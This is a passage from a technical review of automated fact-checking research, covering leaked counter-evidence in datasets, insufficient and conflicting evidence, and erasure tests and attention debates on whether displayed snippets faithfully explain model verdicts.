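Even full documents are no help if nobody has published the evidence against a claim. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that this is the normal situation for new false claims. Their argument has five steps:

1. Automated systems refute a claim by finding text that contradicts it. For example, an interview transcript can refute the claim that the politician Ron DeSantis was never asked about the coronavirus. Glockner and colleagues call this global counter-evidence.
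2. For many false claims, no such text exists when the claim appears. One claim was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had a reason to publish a statement that vaccine production would not kill sharks.
3. Fact-checkers can still refute such claims by finding out why people made them. The shark claim assumed that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and this was false.
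4. That method requires a "source guarantee", meaning assurance that the evidence concerns the claimant's actual source or reasoning. Comparing texts cannot provide it. A report of a Dutch protest against gas extraction refutes a claim about a protest against COVID-19 measures only if both describe the same event.
5. Once fact-checkers publish their findings, counter-evidence exists and other websites repeat it. Datasets compiled later by searching the web include this material, so systems can score well using evidence that nobody had when the claim was new.

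To support steps 2 to 4, Glockner and colleagues studied how fact-checkers at PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 false claims. They set aside 25 that required other skills, such as detecting manipulated images. The fact-checkers had refuted 20 of the remaining 75 (26.7%) mainly with global counter-evidence. Another 49 (65.3%) required a source guarantee. The fact-checkers rebutted the reasoning behind 35 of these claims and traced the other 14 to sources that were not credible, such as satirical articles. The fact-checkers rejected five more claims because no trusted evidence supported them, and relied entirely on experts for the last one.

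The researchers searched MultiFC, a large dataset of real claims and search results, for evidence leaked from existing fact-checks, using links to fact-checking sites and phrases typical of them. The search flagged leaks for 69.7% of the false claims. A manual check confirmed leaks in 97 of 100 flagged claims and found them in 32 of 100 claims that the search had cleared. Together, these figures put the share of false claims with leaked evidence at about 77% (0.697 × 0.97 + 0.303 × 0.32).

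They then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict verdicts from this evidence. The table shows its accuracy, which the paper reports as micro-F1.

| Source of claims | Claims with leaked evidence | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 59.3% | 25.9% |
| Snopes | 68.7% | 57.2% |

On PolitiFact claims overall, the model was right 51.9% of the time when given the claim and the snippets, and 51.3% when given only the snippets. It evidently learned to recognise statements about the verdict, such as "The story is a hoax", and had little need for the claim. The Snopes results are less clear, because most of those claims are false and macro-F1 was slightly lower for the claims with leaks. Since the claims with leaks were not the same as those without, Glockner and colleagues also tested the model on the same claims with leaked and unleaked evidence, and confirmed that leaks affected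 its predictions.

The weakest point is the inference from the 26.7% figure to step 2. That figure describes how fact-checkers refuted the claims, and direct counter-evidence may have existed that they had no need to look for. A different count supports step 2 better. Among the 100 MultiFC claims that the search had cleared, only 15 had unleaked evidence that refuted even part of the claim. But this count depends on what Google returned, and a better search might have found more. Glockner and colleagues also acknowledge that their claims come from two fact-checkers in English-speaking countries with plentiful official records, and reflect what those organizations chose to check.

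In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) also reply that a system that knows who made a claim can ask questions to recover that person's reasons, so a source guarantee may be possible. Leaked evidence is a problem only when the claim is supposed to be new. If a rumour returns after a fact-check, a system should find the published article, and Glockner and colleagues recommend using it for such claims.

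The argument implies that quoted snippets alone cannot justify some correct verdicts. A sentence stating that the vaccines contain no squalene refutes the shark claim only if the reader also knows that the claim depended on squalene. For the five claims that fact-checkers rejected for lack of evidence, there is no passage to quote.

### Restricting evidence by date

Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed AVeriTeC, a dataset of 4,568 real claims, to prevent leaks and insufficient evidence. An annotator reads a published fact-check, turns its reasoning into questions and answers them from web pages. The annotator may not use the fact-check itself as evidence, and the search tool shows only pages dated before the claim. A second annotator, who has not seen the fact-check, then gives a verdict based only on the questions and answers. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat both steps.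 The researchers discard the claim if the verdicts still differ.

About a quarter of the claims needed a second round, which suggests that people who know a case often miss gaps in their evidence. The check tests sufficiency fairly directly, but it cannot detect evidence that misleads both annotators in the same way.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that the protection against leaks is only approximate. Google sometimes misdates pages, and when annotators could not find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check. In the development data, about 6% of answers came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organization had checked the claim earlier.

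Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured the remaining leakage. They found reliable publication dates for 2,232 of 5,565 answers, and 18.8% of these dates were later than the claim. They then asked Qwen3-14B, an open language model, whether claims were supported or refuted, giving it either all the evidence or only evidence they could date to the day of the claim or earlier.

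| Claims | Number | Accuracy with earlier evidence only | Accuracy with all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Some earlier evidence found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The overall gain from using all the evidence is 6.3 points before rounding, but much of it does not come from hindsight. The first row compares having evidence with having none, and some of the excluded pages may have existed in time but lacked a usable date. The second row is a fairer comparison, and Lu and Setiawan treat its gain of 3.1 points as the most that hindsight could contribute.

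The first row covers 54% of the claims, but missing dates could explain much of that figure, so it does not confirm that counter-evidence has usually yet to appear. How often good evidence exists before a claim spreads is still an open question, and Lu and Setiawan consider it more important than the performance of any single detector.

Dating the evidence also does not remove what a model memorised in training. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B claims without evidence, then replaced the names, places and dates with placeholders. Its accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims it labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. For the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, the model's estimated probability of truth fell from 1.00 to 0.00. GPT-2-XL, whose training data end in 2017, became more likely to call the altered claims true, so lost information alone probably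 does not explain Qwen3's drop on true claims. A model that has memorised the outcome can give the right verdict even when its snippets establish little.

Realistic evidence also makes the task harder. Pavlíček and colleagues examined the archived web pages available for 100 AVeriTeC claims. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cite a web page, the archive contained every cited page for 39 and at least one for 66. For many claims, then, a system cannot find the pages the annotators used, though other pages may hold equivalent evidence.

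### Do models notice what is missing?

A system that cannot find enough evidence should report this instead of guessing. To test whether models do so, Atanasova and colleagues took claims that three language models had judged correctly and removed a sentence or phrase from the evidence, keeping the remaining text grammatical. For example, without "in 1935", a sentence about the discovery of uranium-235 cannot be used to check a claim that the discovery was in 2005. Human annotators then judged whether the remaining evidence was sufficient.

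The researchers selected 1,000 cases in which all three models still predicted that the evidence was sufficient. The annotators disagreed in 430 of them. In another 1,000 cases, all three models predicted that information was missing, and the annotators agreed in 972. The models' predictions were therefore much more reliable when they indicated missing information than when they indicated sufficient evidence. Because the researchers chose the cases by the models' predictions, the 43% disagreement rate is not an error rate for ordinary use.

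The results also depended on what the researchers removed. The models detected the loss of a needed date 63% of the time but the loss of a needed adverb only 21% of the time. For example, one claim in the data is that a producer heavily revised a film's screenplay. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows that the producer revised the screenplay but not how much. A reader skimming a snippet could easily miss such a gap too.

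Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models relied on patterns in the claims or on knowledge from training. On claims that need several passages, extra training on shortened evidence raised BERT's macro-F1 in the missing-evidence test from 58 to 75 and its score on ordinary fact-checking by about one point.

A model's ability to recognise insufficient evidence depends on the kind of examples it was trained on. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a model on scientific claims, using a fixed "no evidence" marker for every case of insufficient evidence. The model recognised all new cases with the marker, but none of the 54 cases in which people had confirmed that the evidence was related to the claim but incomplete. In those 54 cases, it gave "not enough information" an average probability of 1.3%.

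Training with unrelated passages was only slightly better. The model recognised 22% of the 54 cases and labelled 57% as support, whereas it recognised 69% when trained with closely related but insufficient passages. Training with random sentences had the same drawback in FEVER. Newer models may avoid the problem unless training introduces it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handled the difficult cases well without extra training but failed in the same way after training on the marker.

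Systems also sometimes fail to give a verdict when they have enough evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that their system had labeled "not enough information" although the correct label was supported or refuted. In 33 of them, the system had retrieved a complete set of evidence. The language model declined to decide in 15 of these cases and reached a verdict in the other 18, but the system's safety rules changed those verdicts to "not enough information", for instance because the model had not marked any passage as supporting its answer. The label is therefore weak evidence that the displayed snippets are insufficient.

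### Claims that need several passages

A set of snippets can be sufficient even if no single snippet is, as with the claim about Acme's founder. An evaluator who judged each snippet separately would mark them all as insufficient.

Models have particular trouble noticing that one of the passages is missing. Atanasova and colleagues removed text from the evidence for claims of this kind, and annotators checked cases where all three models still considered the evidence sufficient. The annotators disagreed with the models in 156 of 200 cases when a whole sentence had been removed, and in 55 of 200 when only a phrase had been.

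More searching does not always complete the set of evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues' system reselects its eight passages whenever a search finds new ones, so a new passage that resembles the claim can displace one needed for the argument.

### Ambiguous claims and one-sided selection

Even plentiful evidence can also fail to settle a claim that has more than one reading. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned yes-or-no search queries into claims to create the first version of a dataset now called AmbiFC. Annotators judged whether each section of a Wikipedia article supported or refuted the claim. For 15% of claims, some sections supported the claim and others refuted it. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in Britain and false in the United States.

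Conflicts also occurred within sections. Of the sections labeled as refuting a claim, 23.1% contained at least one sentence that supported it, so a snippet from such a section can still support the claim.

Annotators often disagreed about these sections, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.361. Thorne and colleagues counted 31,144 sections where annotators disagreed on whether the text either supported or refuted the claim, and 6,248 where they disagreed on which it did. People seem to find it much easier to tell whether evidence is for or against a claim than to decide whether there is enough of it to settle the claim.

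A system that shows only snippets that agree with its verdict hides such conflicts. Suppose it retrieves six passages that support a claim and four that refute it, predicts "supported" and shows the three strongest supporting passages. The evidence then looks unanimous to the reader. If the system instead chose three of the ten passages at random, all three would support the claim with probability (6/10) × (5/9) × (4/8) = 1/6, and the reader would usually see at least one from each side.

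AVeriTeC has a label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims whose evidence conflicts and for claims that are technically true but omit important context. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried assigning it whenever at least one piece of evidence supported a claim and another refuted it. Even with the annotators' own evidence, only 10% of the claims flagged this way deserved the label. The stance model often mistook background information for refutation, and one such error was enough to flag a claim that other evidence supported.

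Later systems have not solved the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in the second AVeriTeC competition, no system scored above 0.1 on the classes for conflicting and insufficient evidence. Until systems can classify conflicts reliably, it is probably safer to show the best passage on each side and let the reader compare them.

Showing both sides also carries a risk, because one side may be less trustworthy than the other. Glockner and colleagues checked 100 false claims from MultiFC and found supporting evidence for 40. In 35 of these cases the evidence was itself misinformation, and in the other five the claim had become true after it was made. Readers therefore need each snippet's source and date as well as its text.

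## Faithfulness: whether the snippet drove the prediction

A snippet is faithful only if the model's prediction depended on it. A snippet the model didn't use can still be relevant, convincing and sufficient to settle the claim. Nobody can tell from the text whether the model used a snippet, so researchers change or remove it and see whether the prediction changes.

### Faithfulness and adequacy

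Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They separate it from plausibility, or adequacy. Two rules for testing follow from this:

- People should not judge faithfulness. If they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation.
- Tests should not use gold evidence. It shows what a model ought to have relied on, and an explanation of a wrong prediction can be faithful too.

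By these rules, neither the 100-case test of the memory network nor the BBC journalists' ratings measured faithfulness.

A snippet can also help users make better decisions without having driven the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more and make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the system reached its answers.

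Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation simplifies the model. They recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs.

### Does a score inside the network explain the prediction?

Mohtarami and colleagues describe the ability to explain its own predictions as a major advantage of their memory network. The argument seems to be:

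1. The network computes similarity scores between the claim and parts of the document.
2. It uses these scores to predict the stance.
3. The highest-scoring snippet therefore explains the prediction.

The first step is correct. The second is correct for the scores of whole paragraphs, but the published equations do not pass the scores of five-word snippets to the classifier.

The conclusion does not follow even for paragraphs, because the classifier also uses the claim's own vectors and averages over all the paragraphs. Suppose, to simplify, that its inputs add up to a score of 3.0 for "disagree":

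| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Claim vectors | 2.0 |
| Average paragraph vector | 0.6 |
| Mean similarity | 0.3 |
| Maximum similarity | 0.1 |

If nine paragraphs contribute equally to the two averages, the top paragraph accounts for 0.1 + (0.6 + 0.3)/9 = 0.2 of the 3.0, or 7%. The system would still display a snippet from that paragraph as the reason for the prediction.

These numbers are invented, and the real network may rely heavily on its top paragraph. To find out, a researcher could blank out that paragraph, recompute the stance, and compare the change with the effect of blanking out other paragraphs. Mohtarami and colleagues report no such test.

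### Erasure tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, define two measures for this kind of test. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted label when it sees the full input x, and let r be the snippet. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

All the probabilities are for the label the model originally predicted, even if the altered input changes its prediction. A faithful snippet should have a high comprehensiveness score, because removing it makes that label much less probable, and a sufficiency score near zero, because the snippet alone gives the label nearly the same probability as the full input. This kind of sufficiency is different from evidential sufficiency.

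Suppose three models each label the Robert Plant claim "refuted" with a probability of 0.90 and display the publicist's denial. The table shows invented probabilities of "refuted" for each model when it receives the claim with different parts of the evidence.

| Evidence given | One denial in the document | Two denials in the document | Model relies on the claim's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
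| Everything except the snippet | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Only the snippet | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the first case, the scores correctly show that the snippet caused the prediction. In the second, the document also quotes Branson's denial, which keeps the probability high when the publicist's denial is removed. The snippet's comprehensiveness is therefore close to zero, even though it influences the model. In the third case, the snippet has almost no influence, yet both scores are the same as in the second, so the two cases can be told apart only by removing all the evidence.

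Passages that work only in combination cause a different problem. Checking whether the director of *Legend* is English takes two passages. If removing either one lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, each has a comprehensiveness of 0.50. If keeping only one also gives 0.40, each has a poor sufficiency score of 0.50. A researcher has to test both together to see that they explain the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, which is often false.

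DeYoung and colleagues applied their measures to a BERT-based model with a macro-F1 of 0.87 on FEVER's supported and refuted claims. They ranked the words of each document by importance in four ways, removed or kept only the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and averaged the results. The gradient method measures how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change in each word's vector. LIME runs the model on many altered versions of the text and fits a simpler model to its outputs. The last column shows how well each ranking puts human-marked words first, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

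| Ranking method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.235 |
| Gradient | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.232 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.244 |

Attention did no better than chance on the three measures, apart from a trivial difference in comprehensiveness. LIME did much better, which is partly to be expected because it chooses words by testing the model on altered text. These results are for individual words, so attention could do better at choosing whole sentences.

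### The dispute over attention

DeClarE uses attention weights to highlight words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against treating such weights as explanations, because they were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance and very different weights could produce the same prediction.

The second finding can arise because an encoder mixes information from neighbouring words, so several words can end up with similar vectors. Suppose three words each point towards "refuted" with a strength of 0.8. Weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a weighted average of 0.8, and so do weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The highlight moves from the first word to the third, but the prediction stays the same.

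Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this test gave the alternative weights too much freedom. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, whereas a working network uses the same parameters to compute the weights for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to produce alternative weights, and concluded that the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention. They also rejected the demand for a unique explanation, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) quotes their view that attention is "an explanation, not the explanation".

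Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Alternative weights are harmless if a highlight only has to show one possible account of the prediction, but they are a serious problem if readers assume the verdict depended on the highlighted words, as users of a fact-checker probably do.

Erasure tests address this second use more directly. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance to see how quickly the prediction changed. Combining each attention weight with its gradient gave a better order than the weight alone. Together with the FEVER results, this suggests that developers should test raw attention weights before presenting them as the reason for a verdict.

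### Inputs unlike the training data

A common objection to erasure tests is that text with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data. The probability may fall because the input is strange, even if the missing words were unimportant.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is incomplete, since removing the words did change that model's output. They are concerned because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output may depend heavily on accidents such as the model's random parameter values before training.

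They give the example of a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. An erasure test replaces the word with a blank symbol that the model never saw in training. Suppose the model gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive and happens to give the blank 0.50. The importance of "excellent" is the difference, 0.45. If the model were retrained from a different random start, it might give the blank 0.90, and the importance would fall to 0.05 even though "excellent" still gets 0.95.

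One remedy is to train the model on such inputs. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, keeping a random 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, including FEVER. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes similar training, because ordinary masked language models train with only 12% or 15% of words hidden and an erasure test may hide all of them. It also adds a statistical test of whether the altered inputs are still unusual for the model.

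Hase and colleagues' method has a drawback for fact-checking because the shortened copies keep their original labels. If most of the evidence is gone but the label is still "refuted", training rewards the model for guessing from what is left, including the wording of the claim. Both methods also produce a new model, so they do not validate explanations from a model already in use.

Removing whole sentences probably causes less of this problem than removing scattered words, because an article with one sentence missing still reads like an article. A sentence on its own, however, may be unusual input for a model trained on long documents. Removing other sentences of similar length would show how much of the effect comes from removing any sentence of that length.

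### Verdicts from the claim alone

Models that ignore the evidence are a practical problem. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) trained BERT to label FEVER claims without showing it any evidence. The model was right 61.7% of the time, only about 8 points below a leading system that used evidence. Always giving the same label would have been right 33.3% of the time.

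Many labels could be predicted from the wording of the claims alone. In the training data, claims containing "did not" were labeled "refuted" 83% of the time, and those containing "yet to" 90% of the time, because annotators often created false claims by adding a negation. General knowledge seems to have contributed less, since an older claim-only model scored 57.3% with word vectors learned from other text and 54.1% with random ones.

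A claim-only model shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that models given evidence use it. To test whether they do, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and evidence sentence for each of 239 original pairs, keeping the relation between them but changing the fact. For example, the original claim and evidence both call Tim Roth an English actor, and the new ones both call him American. Each evidence sentence supports its own claim and refutes the other, so a claim's wording gives no clue to the label.

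| Model | Accuracy on FEVER (supported and refuted) | Accuracy on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN, from a leading FEVER system | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so these models made little use of the evidence on the new test. Besides the wording of the claims, BERT may have relied on what it learned from Wikipedia, since some of the new evidence is false.

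More training can reduce the problem. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) trained BERT on about 700 extra examples of this kind. Its accuracy on a balanced test rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.9% to 78.8%, partly because the extra data had no "not enough information" examples. When they penalized changes to the parameters most important for FEVER, accuracy was 82.2% on FEVER and 85.1% on the balanced test.

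### Verdicts from the evidence alone

A model can also use the snippets while ignoring the claim. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, trained models on real claims from Snopes and PolitiFact, each with ten search snippets. BERT's macro-F1 was:

| Input | Snopes | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.312 | 0.282 |
| Snippets only | 0.321 | 0.359 |
| Both | 0.313 | 0.292 |

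The model performed best when it was given only the evidence, without the claim. As Hansen and colleagues point out, a search could return the same evidence for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat", and a model given only that evidence cannot label both correctly. It must be using patterns in the snippets that tend to go with true or false claims. The researchers had removed results from the website that checked each claim, but leaked text from other fact-checks is a likely source of these patterns.

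A snippet can pass an erasure test even if the model never compared it with the claim. For example, removing a snippet that says a story is a hoax may change the prediction only because the model reacted to the word "hoax." Keeping the snippet and changing the claim would show whether the prediction also depends on the claim.

Hansen and colleagues also removed the snippets one after another. BERT with both inputs lost very little accuracy, while an LSTM and a random forest (a combination of decision trees, here based on word counts) lost a lot. The same snippet can therefore faithfully explain one model's verdict but not another's.

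Later results are less extreme. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing*, tested four models, including BERT and DeClarE, on claims from the same two websites. When training and test claims came from the same website, using both inputs always gave the best macro-F1, but by only 0.9 to 2.7 points over the better single input. When they trained the models on one website and tested them on the other, macro-F1 with both inputs fell from 0.65–0.67 to 0.49–0.56.

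Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, asked whether such models are "fact-checking" or "gut-checking", meaning that they react to style and emotion. In one treatment, they kept only the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the text. On Snopes, this raised the macro-F1 of BERT with both the claim and the snippets from 0.295 to 0.340, putting it 0.046 ahead of the snippets-only version, which it had trailed by 0.003. On PolitiFact, the snippets-only version stayed ahead after every treatment.

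The Snopes result suggests that stylistic words had interfered with the model's comparison of the claim with the evidence. Kelk and colleagues also improved the scores by adding measures of emotion. This improvement shows that emotional language helps predict the verdicts, but not that the original model relied on it.

### Random snippets in X-FACT

Replacing snippets with irrelevant ones is a simple way to measure what they contribute. Gupta and Srikumar (2021) did this in *X-FACT* with a multilingual dataset. Hu and colleagues later found that dataset's search snippets sufficient for fewer than half of the claims they examined. The table shows macro-F1, averaged over four runs, for new claims from the same websites and languages as the training data.

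| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Claim only | 38.2 |
| Claim and random snippets in the same language | 37.5 |
| Claim and its own snippets | 38.9 |
| Claim and details such as the speaker, website and date | 39.4 |
| Claim, its own snippets and these details | 41.9 |

The model scored only 1.4 points higher with real snippets than with random ones, and the random-snippet score had a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs. When the model also had details about the claim, snippets added a clearer 2.5 points. On claims from new websites, the claim-only model did slightly better than the one with real snippets.

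Gupta and Srikumar trained a separate model on the random snippets, and it probably learned to ignore them. The comparison therefore measures how much information real snippets add, but not how much the model trained on real snippets depends on them. To measure that dependence, a researcher would give random snippets to the model trained on real ones and count how many of its verdicts change.

### A correct snippet beside an unrelated verdict

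Readers are most misled when a correct snippet appears beside a verdict that the model reached from the claim alone. Schuster and colleagues mention the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until Simona Halep won in July 2019. In FEVER's training data, claims containing "failed to" were labeled "refuted" 88% of the time. A model that relied on this phrase would label the claim "refuted", which is now correct, and a separate selector could display a sentence about Halep's win.

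The verdict and snippet are both correct, so the system would do well on tests of adequacy and evidential sufficiency, and on the FEVER score. But the model would also have labeled the claim refuted in 2018, when it was true, and it would give the same verdict for a player who never won.

Readers can notice a problem when a snippet is irrelevant, but a correct snippet hides the model's shortcut. After several correct snippets, a busy reader may stop comparing snippets with verdicts and accept a verdict that the displayed snippet contradicts. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the judge mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning, there can be legal consequences.

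### Causes that a snippet leaves out

Even a snippet that influenced the verdict may be only part of the cause. Popat and colleagues' 2017 system combines the stance of each article with the reliability of its source, defined as the share of the source's articles that support true claims or refute false ones. The system multiplies each article's probabilities of "true" and "false" by its source's reliability and adds up the results.

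Suppose there are two articles about the Plant claim, with invented numbers:

| Article | Probability of "true" | Probability of "false" | Source reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repeating the story | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B, denying it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With equal weights, "true" scores 1.1 and "false" scores 0.9, so the verdict is "true". With the reliability weights, "true" scores 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.45 and "false" scores 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.75. The verdict changes to "false" although the articles and their snippets are the same.

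Popat and colleagues measured how much each factor mattered by training versions of the system with different inputs. Macro-averaged accuracy is the average of two figures, the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false claims.

| Input | Macro-averaged accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stance | 68.97% |
| Language style | 69.07% |
| Stance and language style | 73.76% |
| Stance and source reliability | 79.67% |
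| All three | 82.00% |

Adding source reliability to stance raised accuracy by 10.7 points. But the paper's sample explanations show only the verdict and a passage, so a reader would not know when an article's source had decided the verdict. The articles' style was also as informative as their stance, and a short quotation may not show that style.

These are averages from separately trained models, so they do not show what decided any particular verdict. A developer could find out by recalculating the verdict with equal weights, and tell the reader whenever the result changes.

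### Tests of language models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models can also base a verdict on what they memorised in training (parametric knowledge). In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without giving it any evidence. The model answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of them and gave a verdict on the rest.

They then had the model write supporting, refuting or neutral documents about each claim. A fact-checking system used these documents to search for evidence. About half of the evidence it retrieved was unique to each of the three versions, but the verdicts stayed much the same. This could mean either that the verdicts did not depend much on the evidence or that the different passages supported the same verdict, as with the two denials.

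*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models can check many claims from memory, but that their accuracy also depends on how much text is in the prompt and where the relevant evidence appears. A displayed snippet doesn't show readers how long the prompt was or where in it the evidence appeared.

Swapping the evidence is often more informative than removing it, because the input still looks normal and the correct answer changes. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) tested this on FEVER with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the model's internal vectors for different parts of the text. With only the evidence vectors, the classifier was right about 44% of the time. When they swapped the evidence but kept the claim, its predictions matched the new evidence in 46% of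 cases and the original label in 23%.

With the claim's vectors included, accuracy was about 84%, and 99% for a small model trained from scratch. Ananthula and Kumarappan take this as a sign that the models exploit the claim's wording. But the model trained from scratch also followed the swapped evidence 97% of the time, which it could not have done from the claim's wording alone, because the claim had not changed. A likelier explanation is that the claim comes after the evidence in the input, so its vectors can include information about both. The evidence vectors are computed before the model reaches the claim, so the low accuracy from them is not surprising.

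Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, developed an erasure test that deals better with redundant evidence:

1. The model gives a verdict and cites the sentences it relied on.
2. The researchers remove those sentences and ask again.
3. They remove any newly cited sentences and repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.

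A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once no evidence remains. In one example, the claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Llama 3 labels it as supported and cites the right sentence. After the researchers remove that sentence, the model still labels the claim as supported and cites another sentence that does not establish it.

The test has three scores, which are all 1 for a model that drops its verdicts as soon as the first cited evidence is gone. Suppose accuracy against the original labels is 0.90 at first and 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45 after three rounds of removal:

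- Immediate sensitivity is 1 − 0.60/0.90 = 0.33.
- End-state retention is 1 − 0.45/0.90 = 0.50. Despite the name, a higher score means that the model retained fewer of its verdicts.
- Ideal offset is 1 minus the average accuracy after removal, or 1 − (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.45)/3 = 0.48.

Deng and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off above zero for the models they tested, and concluded that these models rely more on their memory (parametric knowledge) than on the evidence. Some of the remaining accuracy could come from evidence that was not removed, since a model may never cite every useful sentence. They also report that 73.3% of the most active neurons (the model's small computing units) were the same whether the model used evidence or only its memory, while others were specific to one condition. This is weak support for their conclusion, because any large change to the prompt may activate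 different neurons.

Deng and colleagues also trained models to depend more on evidence. Each claim appears twice in the training data, once with the full text and its correct label, and once with the gold evidence removed and the label "not enough information". The rest of the document stays in place, so the model has to recognise that related text is not enough. Hase and colleagues, by contrast, kept the original label in training after removing most of the words.

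Gold evidence is often incomplete, so Deng and colleagues first had three language models look for unmarked evidence and added the sentences that most of the three selected. Without this step, training could have taught the fact-checking model to abstain even when good evidence remained. On four datasets, the resulting models depended more on the evidence than models with standard training did.

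## Models that may decide only from the snippets they select

Erasure tests check after a prediction whether it depended on a snippet, whereas select-then-predict models are designed to guarantee that dependence in advance. A selector picks passages from the document, and a predictor gives the verdict using only those passages. All the information the predictor gets from the document is therefore in the selected passages, and the system can display all of them.

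For a model to decide only from the snippets it selects, its predictor has to process the selected words from scratch. If the predictor instead receives sentence vectors that an encoder computed from the whole document, those vectors may carry information from sentences the reader never sees.

### The original selector and predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, used this design to predict the ratings in beer reviews. Their selector gives every word a probability of being kept and draws a selection at random from these probabilities. The predictor reads only the kept words and predicts a rating. Training minimizes the average of

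cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped words).

The second term favors short selections, and the third favors phrases over scattered words. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02, keeping words 2 to 4 of a six-word text adds a penalty of 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.07, while keeping words 1, 3 and 5 adds 3 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.13. Training does not require data with marked evidence.

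This network is hard to train because a word is either kept or dropped, so the cost does not change smoothly with the selection. The average cost does change smoothly, but computing it exactly means going through every possible selection. A review of 145 words, about the average length, has 2¹⁴⁵ of them, or roughly 4 × 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few selections z and estimate the direction in which to change the selector's parameters θ by averaging

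cost(z) × (gradient of log p(z) with respect to θ).

Moving against this direction makes selections with high loss less probable. The estimate is noisy with only a few samples. The selector and predictor also depend on each other, because the predictor learns only from the words the selector keeps, and the selector learns only from how well the current predictor uses those words.

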